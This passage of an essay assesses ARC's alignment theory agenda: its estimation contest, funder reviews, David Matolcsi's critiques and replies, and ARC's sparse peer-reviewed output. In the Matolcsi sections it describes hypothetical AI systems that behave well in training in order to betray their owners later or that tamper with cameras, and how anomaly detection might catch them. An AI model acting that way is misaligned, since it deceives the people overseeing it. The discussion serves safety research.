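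The prizes help explain this. Four fifths of the Phase 1 money goes to the entrants with the three lowest scores. Anyone who explains a good trick before the deadline helps rivals and gains nothing in the ranking. The prize for algorithmic contribution encourages entrants to explain their methods, since ARC is much more likely to award it to someone who has submitted a technical write-up. Fourteen of the write-ups in the census appeared between 14 and 18 August, around the deadline for that prize.

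Entrants still had some reasons to keep their methods secret after Phase 1 closed. The Phase 2 prizes are twice as large, so a method that did well in Phase 1 may still be worth hiding. Entrants can also send their write-ups to the organisers privately. But winners must release their code under an open-source licence to receive a prize, so the leading method should become public unless its author turns the prize down.

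Published work has already helped entrants improve their results. The entrant pranay212 combined one team's way of skipping inactive neurons with a related set of evenly spread directions, and reduced the lowest documented error from 218 to 155 billionths. Another entrant, keenanpepper, published two large datasets of random networks during the contest, which other teams used to test their ideas.

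The census relies largely on entrants' own measurements, and its author prepared it with help from a language model. It is a good guide to what people tried and why it failed, but not to what the strongest entrants know.

### What the score leaves to people

When a program compares two estimates, the result doesn't depend on who wrote them or whether ARC likes the idea. This removes the main weakness of the 2022 contest, in which ARC judged arguments by its own sense of what was plausible. But it also limits the contest to a question with a numerical answer. No program could score a strategy for making a reporter honest, because nobody has defined what the predictor knows.

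Even in the numerical contest, people have to judge what counts as computation. The entrant mliston found that the software undercounted one operation, which allowed about twice as much sampling for the same budget. They reported the fault and declared their best score, 86 billionths, invalid. Two other entries, with scores of about 0.1 and 1.5 billionths, disappeared from the public leaderboard in the final rescoring. The census author knew of no public explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether those entries exploited a fault, were fitted to the public networks, or broke some other rule.

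In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, the entrant marius_binner pointed to a submission that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that only the re-run on fresh networks would decide the prizes, which makes memorising the public ones useless. For Phase 2, AIcrowd has also banned any computation outside the software it uses to count operations. Automated checks look for violations, and a person reviews unclear cases.

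The score also doesn't measure whether a method is mechanistic, so ARC judges that itself when it awards the prize for algorithmic contribution. ARC wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that it would probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas improved performance most. Heavy use of sampling or finely tuned constants counts against an entry. This prize again depends on ARC's opinion, but ARC can now check an idea against a measured improvement.

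After Phase 1, the organisers also made the networks wider and shallower, reducing the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. In AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), they wrote that the best methods had tended to be variations of sampling, and that they changed the shape so that methods like cumulant propagation could compete. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, the change lowers the limit on the third-order method's squared error about 500-fold, while the budget still allows about the same number of sampling runs.

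Jamesrahenry's own tests also suggest that the change will help. Simple formulas and plain sampling did about equally well on networks of the Phase 1 shape, but at a width of 1,024 the formulas stayed ahead up to at least 48 layers. The best sampling entries are several times better than plain sampling, though, so these tests don't settle who will win.

Phase 2 closes to submissions on 17 October 2026, and an entrant on AIcrowd's forum said winners would be announced on 15 November. A win for a mechanistic method would show that it can beat strong competition on wide, fairly shallow random networks, where ARC's theory already predicts an advantage for such methods. If sampling wins again, ARC will have more reason to doubt that its methods can handle even random networks, which it hopes to start from and work up to trained ones.

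## Expert judgement: funders, a former researcher and ARC's own forecasts

A program can rank estimates of a network's average output, but the ranking doesn't show whether better estimates will ever make AI safer, so donors have to ask people who know the work. Many of those people have worked at ARC, helped to fund it, or collaborated with its founder.

### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

An unusually frank account of how a funder judged alignment theory comes from 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results. Four of the five that MIRI sent concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. ARC's heuristic estimators address much the same problem.

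Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, partly because older papers might include collaborations with Paul Christiano, one of the funder's four technical advisors. The other three were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two advisors reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. The funder also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and how it might make AI safer. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

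They found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was a paper on how a system can reason about computations like its own. The paper's only outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

The advisors also considered whether solving MIRI's research problems would matter, which conference referees seldom have to decide. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That objection doesn't apply to ARC, which studies neural networks.

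MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about the research. But a group that had made no progress could have made the same prediction, so the fact that it came true is only weak evidence of progress. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to its approach.

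It gave MIRI $500,000 for a year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. Its staff thought any annual sum between zero and $1.5 million was defensible. Most of their reasons for giving had little to do with the five results. They doubted their own assessment, wanted more people in the field, credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and took into account the staff time MIRI had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant that September as the largest it had ever received. A donor who saw only the sum could easily have mistaken the grant for an endorsement of the research.

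A year later, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017). The main reason was a very positive review from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. The review covered logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Logical induction was the only result that no outsider had reviewed in 2016, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

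The funder's advisors were still sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy said the case for a "nontrivial chance" that MIRI's research was extremely valuable had become much more robust, but it didn't claim that the research was probably valuable. For a funder looking for long shots, one enthusiastic expert can reasonably outweigh several unimpressed ones. But the more experts a funder consults, the more likely it is to find an enthusiast. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as well qualified who was as excited about the work, and it didn't name the reviewer or report how many others had read the result.

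### Grants to ARC and newer money for theory

ARC's grants came with much less explanation. Open Philanthropy gave it $265,000 because it was developing alignment strategies "that can be adopted by industry today and scaled to future machine learning systems". It gave nearly the same reason for a second grant, of $1.25 million over two years, made in November 2022 (Good Ventures, *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)*, 2022). When it announced the second grant, Open Philanthropy mentioned earlier support in March 2022, presumably the $265,000.

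The funder mentions no paper, outside review or reservations in either explanation. It may have examined the work closely in private, but outsiders can't learn from an unpublished assessment. Both grants were for general support, and by November 2022 ARC was also running its evaluations project, so the larger grant was not specifically an endorsement of its theory work.

The funder and ARC had close ties. Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy, and Ajeya Cotra worked there when she co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge. The 2016 assessment of MIRI expressed the judgement of three people. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, later commented on the latent knowledge report and earned a credit in ARC's first contest. People this close to ARC could understand its plans far better than a stranger could, but they were not independent judges of them.

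Governments have since begun to fund alignment theory too. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from public and private funders, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, then shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Individual grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute.

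Theory is prominent in the project. My Research Connect's notice for applicants, *AISI Alignment Project*, lists the priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian projects in the same scheme that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics. Each receives up to $165,000 a year.

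The awards show that the funders consider theory worth trying, but they are weak evidence that it is working, because the funders were choosing among proposals for future research. Hundreds of institutions applied, but the people qualified to advise on such work come from a small group. The UK government named Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln to the project's advisory board. Both have worked on questions close to ARC's, and Lincoln co-wrote one of ARC's 2024 preprints.

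The largest recent grant went to a newer organisation, Resolution. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $160 million from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, for alignment theory and experiments that AI systems would partly automate. The base sum is $108 million, enough to fund ARC's theory programme for about 50 years at its 2024 cost. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, both of which a funder can check without deciding whether any of the theory is right.

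### A researcher who left

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and ARC lists him as a contributor to AlgZoo, its project on tiny trained models. In 2025 he published three posts on why he had become sceptical. ARC recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. Matolcsi now works at the European AI Office and writes in a personal capacity.

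Soon after joining, Matolcsi volunteered to write public accounts of the agenda. He kept putting it off because he couldn't describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. He warns that his posts may still misrepresent them. He may have missed something they understood, or the plan may have been too vague for anyone else to restate. Christiano has since acknowledged that ARC had no clear view in 2025 on at least one of the questions Matolcsi raised, so vagueness was probably part of the problem.

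In his first post, Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model usually continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, so anyone explaining the model has to accept the pairing as a brute fact about its training data, which Matolcsi called an empirical regularity. But if researchers can accept brute facts, they might also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", and they would then learn nothing about deception from their explanation. He knew of no rule that would allow the first fact and exclude the second.

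Trying to explain everything would not solve this. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If ARC rewarded its explanation-finding program for connecting such facts, the program could use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it found anything relevant to deception.

Matolcsi also doubts the principle that every striking mathematical fact has a simple explanation. His most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, the claim that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe this, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument for it. The researchers therefore have to expect either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation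 nobody has found.

His second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), covers ARC's hope, now mostly set aside, of flagging outputs that have an unusual cause. If a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of microscopic robots, which never appeared in training, the AI might build its own swarm to stop them. The diamond would be safe, but not for the usual reason, so a strict detector would raise a false alarm. A looser detector might miss a real betrayal, because an AI that behaved well in training only to gain power later would have the same reason for turning on its owners.

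ARC's idea for distinguishing tampering from honest defence was to delete half of the AI's actions and check whether the cameras still agree. An honest defence with half its actions deleted may let the robber get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone, whereas a plan to rig the cameras may leave one showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Matolcsi thinks this is clever but points out that the robber may be trying to rig the cameras too. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions would then leave some cameras undefended, and their conflicting pictures would make it look as if the AI had tampered with them. He reports in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution.

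In the third post, *Low probability estimation* (also the title of the FAR.AI talk mentioned earlier), Matolcsi asks whether anyone could estimate the chance that ChatGPT, given ten random words, will write at least 100 words and end with a death threat. He thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because there are so many unlikely routes to such an ending. His evidence about the method was Wu and Hilton's experiments, which he considers a negative result for ARC's approach because searching for dangerous inputs worked better. ARC's later tests on random networks were more encouraging but did not include such a search.

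Real inputs raise another difficulty. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a request is extremely untrue, unkind and unnecessary, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled requests. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about eight of every trillion requests. But people who write unkind things may also be more likely to write untrue ones, and the model's weights don't necessarily show how much more likely. According to *Low probability estimation*, ARC replied that its estimates only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge. Matolcsi says he tried for a year to understand what that meant, without success.

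He puts the chance of the full plan succeeding at about zero, while he says ARC's researchers usually put it at 10 to 20 percent. He refused to raise his figure just to be modest, because the stakes are so high that even a small chance would have been an argument for staying. He also thinks his former colleagues would leave if they shared his view. If he is right, the people still at ARC will always be more optimistic than the full group who have studied its plans closely. Neyman was part of that more optimistic group when he wrote on ARC's blog that 2025 had brought the organization's fastest progress in years.

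### The replies

Jacob Hilton replied in the comments that Matolcsi's posts described ARC's plan and its usual responses well. He shared several of the worries, including those about false alarms and brute facts. He thought the best case for the agenda was an intermediate goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks. He expected such a theory to be useful for something even if the plans Matolcsi criticised had to change.

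Matolcsi replied that even this goal would require dealing with brute facts. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still wanted to develop explanations first, because he expected them to make the problem more concrete. Hilton had strong reasons to defend ARC's agenda, so his concession is good evidence that the objection was sound.

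Dmitry Vaintrob changed his mind in the other direction. He spent about three months at ARC as an intern in 2024 and left thinking that its researchers had confused two separate subjects. Logic and statistics both produce simple patterns, he argued, but that doesn't mean one theory covers both. Similarly, chemistry and information theory are separate subjects, even though chemists and information theorists are both interested in DNA.

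In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025), Vaintrob withdrew that objection because he had come to see how ARC's no-coincidence principle connects the two subjects. Suppose a circuit always outputs 0. The reason might be statistical, such as a final step that outputs 1 only if 100 random-looking bits match a fixed pattern, which will almost never happen. It might also be logical, as when the circuit checks cases of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved claim about prime numbers, and outputs 1 only if it finds a counterexample. If every surprising behaviour has a reason, a language for stating reasons must be able to express both kinds.

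Vaintrob still thinks the most ambitious version of the principle must fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* therefore defends ARC's question, but he doesn't argue that answering it would make AI safe.

Vaintrob was not convinced of the idea during his three months at ARC, and says a later conversation with the famous computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind. Aaronson explained the idea in terms that suited a mathematician, but Vaintrob admits that his respect for Aaronson probably also swayed him. Donors who can't follow the mathematics are likely to rely on reputation even more.

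After returning to ARC, Christiano wrote his own reply to Matolcsi in 2026. He said ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the questions, and that these were bolder and more falsifiable. In 2025 ARC had been willing to treat some facts about a network's behaviour as brute facts, such as the value a chess program assigns to its queen. It now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, it expects to be able to calculate from the weights how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by using the same amount of computation to play games.

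Brute facts would then matter only for data from the outside world, where ARC would prefer the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC would try to derive that claim from simpler facts. Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve explaining. It wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps answer typical questions about the network, and would leave unimportant details to the estimator.

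Christiano acknowledged that these changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. They also help outsiders, who can test a claim about chess programs much more easily than a promise to explain whatever turns out to matter. So far, the answers are mostly new conjectures. ARC has not explained a chess program, and it can't yet match sampling on a 432-weight model.

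Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail. Mike Winer notes, in his overview for the Alignment Research Center, that Matolcsi's posts leave out much of what ARC now considers central. The posts are therefore better evidence about ARC's 2024 agenda than about its current one. Matolcsi said that a single method that explained several small networks performing different tasks would give him hope that it could extend to more realistic cases. ARC had not published such a method by October 2026.

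### Christiano's odds and time limit

Christiano's 10 percent refers to three goals, which he spells out in a footnote to *Returning to ARC*. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods would have to work for models trained on real-world data. And it would have to use the resulting estimates to answer questions that sampling can't, but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model. ARC would have to do all this before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

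He gives less than even odds to the riskier of his two main assumptions, that finding explanations is not much harder than finding the behaviour they explain. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller benefits along the way, might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. In *Returning to ARC* he treats this small reduction as a reason to join, because he thinks very few other projects offer as much.

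The post is partly a recruitment notice, so Christiano has a motive to make the work sound promising. Although he forecasts a 90 percent chance of failure, candidates who accept his view of the stakes would find even a 10 percent chance of success attractive. But the 10 percent figure is at the bottom of the range Matolcsi remembered, so there is no sign that Christiano inflated it to attract applicants.

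We can't learn much from one event about who is the better forecaster. The Brier score, a common measure, gives each forecaster a penalty equal to the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If ARC fails, which both Christiano and Matolcsi consider likely, their penalties would barely differ, at 0.01 for Christiano and about zero for Matolcsi. If it succeeds, the penalties would be 0.81 and about 1.

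The time limit could provide evidence sooner. Christiano saw a "significant probability" that, if ARC's plan is going to fail, its researchers will find out within six to twelve months of his post, which means between February and August 2027. This gives donors a date to ask what ARC has learned and makes it more awkward for ARC to keep asking for more time. MIRI's prediction about its reviewers put no such pressure on MIRI, because it expected them to be unimpressed in either case.

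However, he did not predict that the question would be settled by then, so a failure by ARC in 2029 would not contradict anything he wrote. How much a quiet year should reassure donors depends on what "significant" means. The table is based on his 10 percent chance of success and on the assumption that ARC would not abandon a plan that was going to work.

| If ARC fails, chance that it finds out within a year | Overall chance that it reports failure by August 2027 | Chance of success if it reports no failure |
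|---|---|---|
| 25% | 22.5% | 13% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 31% |

Unless Christiano meant something close to the last row, donors should be only slightly more hopeful if there has been no bad news by August 2027. They would also need positive results to be much more hopeful.

His condition is also too vague for an outsider to score. He gave no number for "significant" and named no experiment whose failure would end the project, and ARC itself would decide whether its plan had failed. He was more specific in the comments on *Returning to ARC*, where he said ARC was prepared to give up on any method that didn't scale as well as training itself, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". He gave no date for either. If he had instead given a probability that ARC would match sampling on the 432-weight model by August 2027, anyone with a computer could check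 the forecast.

Several commenters objected to parts of the argument, but none challenged the time limit. One disputed Christiano's premise that existing alignment methods have a good chance of working on much more capable systems, arguing that most of what developers call alignment is ordinary training on tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. Christiano replied that he counts such training as an existing method, and that developers could push it much further than they have. Another commenter warned that compact explanations of how AI systems solve problems might help people build more capable systems.

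The objection most relevant to ARC's plan was that alignment may not be something one can find in a model's weights. Whether an assistant has served someone well depends on what the person meant, what they were mistaken about and who else was affected, and the weights don't determine any of that. Asked a related question, Christiano said ARC was working first on computations, where it can state exactly what it wants to predict. He had some ideas about how to refer to things in the world that nobody can define precisely, but called them "far from a complete story".

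Another commenter dismissed the project as a bet that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists reject that conjecture. Christiano answered that ARC might well fail but that its plan had little to do with P = NP. Neither gave an argument, so readers could judge the two claims only by how much they trusted each person.

Another commenter claimed to have passed ARC's milestone already. They said they had calculated the 432-weight model's accuracy from its weights and got 0.953019, exactly the figure they got by sampling. The summary they posted, which a language model wrote, includes no result for the noise test ARC had suggested to rule out lucky guesses. The commenter kept the code private because they thought it might be dangerous, but offered to show it to anyone at ARC who had half an hour.

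## Why theory agendas yield few peer-reviewed papers

If the commenter who claimed to have passed ARC's milestone had submitted a paper, a referee would have asked to see the code. Researchers usually settle such claims this way, but ARC itself has seldom submitted papers. Five of the nineteen pieces it has released since 2021 were papers, and only two of those are known to have been accepted.

ARC may have few peer-reviewed papers because conferences have no place for its kind of work, or because its thinking changes too fast for their reviews. Its donors and readers may not care whether conferences accept its papers, or it may have had little finished work to submit. The reason should matter to donors, because a shortage of results would be a fault in the research, unlike a shortage of suitable venues.

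### Work that fits no venue

Referees at machine learning conferences usually look for a theorem, an experiment or a comparison with an existing method. ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge had none of these, so a referee who didn't already think the problem important would have had little to assess. A commenter in *Review AI alignment posts*, a LessWrong discussion, says that academic referees seldom examine closely whether a question matters and mostly check that the paper addresses a problem academics already consider important. This works against a paper whose main contribution is a new problem.

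Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel are founding a journal for work of this kind. In *An Alignment Journal* they say they want papers that need a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but don't suit a machine learning conference, for example because they don't improve a benchmark score. The journal's published plans criticise every existing venue. According to the plans, established journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, while conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in what AI can do and have a pool of reviewers that is "restricted, rushed, and weakly motivated". The founders have a reason to criticise the alternatives, and they give no acceptance rates to support these complaints.

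The rules of the new Alignment Journal are more informative, because its editors want to publish theory. They ask for a theorem, an impossibility result, a formal framework, a protocol with an analysed guarantee, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They will reject an agenda or position essay without review if it lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Part of ARC's 2021 report would probably qualify, because it makes a precise claim that training scores can't distinguish two reporters that give the same answers. The rest depends on which failures count as plausible, and ARC never defined that, so even sympathetic editors might ask for a much shorter paper.

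In its October 2024 preprint on heuristic estimators, ARC rejected a condition it had itself proposed. The preprint would suit the journal better, because the editors say they want "formalization attempts that failed for an articulable reason". A conference referee could easily have rejected the paper for that failure.

The two preprints that conferences did accept had the theorems or measurements that referees look for. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson got a more speculative idea through review by pairing it with a theorem. ARC had released the idea, its no-coincidence conjecture, only as a blog post. Dunbar and Aaronson published their version, for wide random networks, in the 2025 proceedings of ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment. A reviewer's summary, which the Alignment Journal reprints, calls the theorem a "fairly straightforward extension of known results" but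 a useful one. This modest theorem was enough at a friendly conference, and ARC could have tried something similar.

Conceptual papers now also have more trouble getting onto arXiv. Since October 2025, its computer science section has considered review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review, according to *Attention Authors* (2025). Moderators previously decided case by case, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*. Authors must now send proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. ArXiv attributed the change to a flood of papers that language models had made quick and easy to write. It called many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies" in a statement quoted by 404 Media.

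The rule removes an easy way to give a problem statement a date and a permanent web address. It also conflicts with the new journal's requirement that every submission already be on a preprint server, so the journal exempts types of paper the server won't accept. But the rule can't explain ARC's publication record before October 2025, and the one preprint ARC has released since then has both theorems and experiments.

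### Research that outruns its reviewers

A group that often restates its problem may lose interest in a paper before the reviews come back. In his 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center, Winer wrote that about 15 months of work had made the two most recent public accounts out of date. Reviews can take up much of such a period. ILIAD's organisers took more than eight months after their 2024 conference to release nine workshop papers. In Proceedings of ILIAD, they called this "silly" and said the process should take two months at most.

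Many alignment researchers avoid the wait for peer review. *Understanding AI alignment research*, a systematic analysis from 2022, describes them exchanging ideas through forum posts, talks, semi-public manuscripts and instant messages. This lets them share more ideas and share them faster, but it leaves the research scattered.

Slow review harms authors less than it seems to, though. Once a preprint is public, other people can use it, and its authors can start on something else while the referees read. ARC's backdoor theorems remained true when ARC adopted a new goal in 2025. Slow refereeing is a good reason to post a preprint before submitting the paper, but not to skip submission.

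Parts of the agenda also stayed the same for long periods. The October 2024 preprint returned to an open problem that ARC had posed 23 months earlier, which left time for more than one round of refereeing. When ARC did change direction, unfinished research delayed its next paper, not refereeing. In November 2025, Neyman wrote for ARC that its new results were "not yet ready for publication". The researchers had a sketch of a proof for random networks but were still expanding it and checking the details. They released the preprint six months later.

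### What researchers say about submitting

In *Publish or perish*, David Krueger, then working in a university computer science department, gives a stylised account of several conversations with alignment researchers outside academia. He urged them to publish at machine learning conferences. They replied that it would take a lot of work, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that "all the people I want to talk to are already working with me". Krueger concluded that their funding should depend on producing work that outsiders can follow.

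One researcher who disagreed had written no refereed papers in two years of full-time alignment work, and said the decision was "not even a close call". They thought aiming for conferences would cut some people's useful output in half, or by more if it influenced which problems they chose. They had reached plenty of neuroscientists without refereed papers. People who had written refereed papers sometimes told the researcher that they might be the first person, apart from referees and collaborators, to have read the work closely.

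Another commenter, who writes for both forums and refereed outlets, thought researchers were weighing the wrong things. The burden of publishing falls on the author, but most of the benefit goes to other people, so authors who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The commenter also warned that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when referees would quickly show that their work was half-finished or already known. Donors should take this warning seriously, because a group whose members talk mainly to each other can't easily notice the problem.

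Krueger himself suggested, admittedly cynically, that staying out of journals protects researchers from competition, since anyone interested in the subject has to come and talk to them. Commenters pointed out that anyone can follow a link to a forum post. ARC's writing is also free to read, but it can still be hard to understand. Matolcsi struggled to restate ARC's plan even while he worked there. Informal writing can therefore keep outsiders away even if nobody intends it to.

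ARC has had little outside pressure to submit papers for peer review. Open Philanthropy did not mention papers in its published reasons for its two grants. ARC also has few people to rewrite its work for submission. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists communication among the tasks he wants a new chief of staff to take over. Still, submitting a paper doesn't take much time once a preprint exists. If two of ARC's five researchers each spent a month preparing a preprint for a conference, ARC would lose about 3 percent of its research time for the year. Turning a blog post into a paper could take far longer.

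These incentives may explain why ARC's refereed output is low, but not why it varies. ARC has relied on donors throughout, yet it released no preprints in 2023 and three in 2024. Individual careers may explain some of the exceptions. Gabriel Wu, first author on the rare-outputs paper, was an ARC intern who also wrote his undergraduate thesis on a related method, and a conference paper would have been worth more to him than to Christiano. But the backdoor paper's four authors were all ARC researchers, so career pressure can't be the full explanation.

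Stronger incentives to publish would also have drawbacks. One of Krueger's commenters described academics who exaggerate their results, follow fashions and split one result into several papers. If ARC's donors demanded peer-reviewed papers, ARC might publish more without making more progress.

### Comments as a form of review

The Alignment Forum's founders hoped it would perform many of a journal's functions. Pablo (2022), an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, quotes their view that an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". On that view, ARC's work has been under review from the start. A participant in *Review AI alignment posts* was doubtful, because forum comments seldom deal with technical details and many commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge them.

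ARC's experience suggests that forums work well for reviewing arguments but poorly for reviewing proofs. Readers of the 2021 report responded with new strategies, and Hilton conceded a point about brute facts in the discussion of Matolcsi's posts. No conference would have asked its referees to examine ARC's whole plan in that way. But the forum post on rare outputs received no comments, while the conference that accepted the paper had to find people to read it. Long proofs usually need an assigned reviewer because few people will check them for pleasure.

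*Against EA community received wisdom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends peer review. It argues that decision-makers can't become experts in every subject they rely on, and that many communities have looked for the best way to establish what is true, with almost every academic discipline settling on peer review. This is a good argument for fields whose members broadly agree on what a good result looks like, but it is weaker for alignment theory, where researchers often disagree about that.

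The choice of referee also matters a great deal. For its first proceedings, ILIAD randomly assigned two papers to each person who had submitted one. People often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the organisers found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard. An acceptance from that process is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than one from a specialist who had time to check the argument.

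Peer review can help with recruitment and citations even when the referees are lenient. Krueger's commenters thought that early-career researchers struggle to be taken seriously without an official publication record, and that people who publish only on LessWrong get fewer citations and less credit for their ideas. ARC judges recruits by working with them, so it may underrate how much they need papers to show their next employer.

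### Too little to submit

The least flattering explanation is that for several years ARC had few results a referee could check. At the end of 2023 it still had no definition of knowledge, no estimator that met all its conditions, and no complete solution to the two algorithmic problems in its prize contest.

If ARC published few papers mainly because it had few results, papers should have appeared soon after it had something to prove or measure. This is roughly what happened with the backdoor theorems and the random-network preprint.

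ARC could probably have written a smaller paper on cumulant propagation much earlier, however, since other researchers published on a simpler version of the method years before ARC released a paper devoted to it. ARC also left its 2023 experiments unpublished at the time and never announced finished versions of its two 2024 drafts. Outsiders can't tell whether that work failed or nobody had time to finish it.

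### Paid referees, borrowed academics and language models

For its 2025 proceedings, ILIAD offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing a public summary of an accepted paper. The total came to about $850 per paper. The Alignment Journal, which grew out of this experiment, plans to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and expects to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper. Its founders estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so careful refereeing would add 1.5 to 6 percent to that cost.

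The money should also pay for a summary of each accepted paper. A reviewer will describe the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and the authors can block the summary only by withdrawing the paper. A donor who can't follow the mathematics would learn much more from this summary than from an acceptance decision or a conference's name.

The payments could be too low for referees of papers like ARC's. One suggested scale starts at $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices. Most of the proofs for ARC's random-network paper are in a supplement, so a referee would earn nothing extra for checking them, which is the hardest part of the job. The founders have anticipated problems with long appendices and may adjust the page count to reflect the work involved.

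By autumn 2026 the Alignment Journal was inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The journal has close ties to ARC. Christiano and Geoffrey Irving are on its advisory board, and Riedel is one of its two managing editors. Irving and Riedel both commented on ARC's random-network work before its release. Advisers don't normally handle papers, and the managing editors leave scholarly decisions to eight senior editors. Even so, outsiders would have reason to ask who had refereed a paper from ARC.

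Another remedy is to let academics write the papers. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer says the search for better estimators is easy to divide up. One academic could extend the work on simple networks to transformers, another could study Turing machines (an abstract model of computation), and a third could take a problem from condensed matter physics. Academics have strong reasons to publish, so this could produce more peer-reviewed papers on ARC's questions.

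This would work only for problems that ARC can already state clearly. Winer says that the questions about real-world data currently require too much background to hand over, and mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't have a precise conjecture to work on. More refereed papers on estimation could therefore make the agenda look healthier than it is, while the parts most directly concerned with deception made no progress.

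Language models make papers easier to write but not necessarily easier to check. At the Alignment Journal's suggested rates, one ordinary review of a paper as long as the 82-page report from ARC's 2026 contest would cost $1,740 if all 82 pages were main text. The journal's founders intend to let authors and referees use language models freely. They may also buy reports from a specialised AI review service for $30 to $50 a paper, and would probably show these to referees only after the referees had posted their own. The journal is also developing other tools.

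There is some evidence that automated tools can help peer reviewers. At ICLR 2025, the conference that accepted ARC's paper on rare outputs, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave reviewers automated feedback on their reviews and let them decide how to use it. The reviews became more specific and easier for authors to act on, but this doesn't show that the reviewers caught more mistakes.

### Matching the explanations to the years

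No single explanation covers ARC's whole record:

| Period | What ARC released | Most likely explanation | Evidence that complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | A problem statement, informal posts and a preprint of definitions | Few suitable venues and few checkable results | The preprint's appendix had a method that could have supported a smaller paper |
| 2023 | No research | Few checkable results | ARC ran experiments that it didn't publish at the time |
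| 2024 | Three preprints and three posts | Weak incentives, for the two drafts left unfinished | Conferences accepted at least two of the preprints |
| 2025 | Two posts | Unfinished proofs after a change of goal | Dunbar and Aaronson got a paper on ARC's conjecture through review |
| 2026, to October | One preprint and three posts | Too early to say | A revised version of the preprint thanks anonymous reviewers |

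Slow refereeing is the weakest of the four explanations in every period. A shortage of results seems to have mattered most, especially in 2023, but the evidence is circumstantial because outsiders don't know what ARC wrote but chose not to submit.

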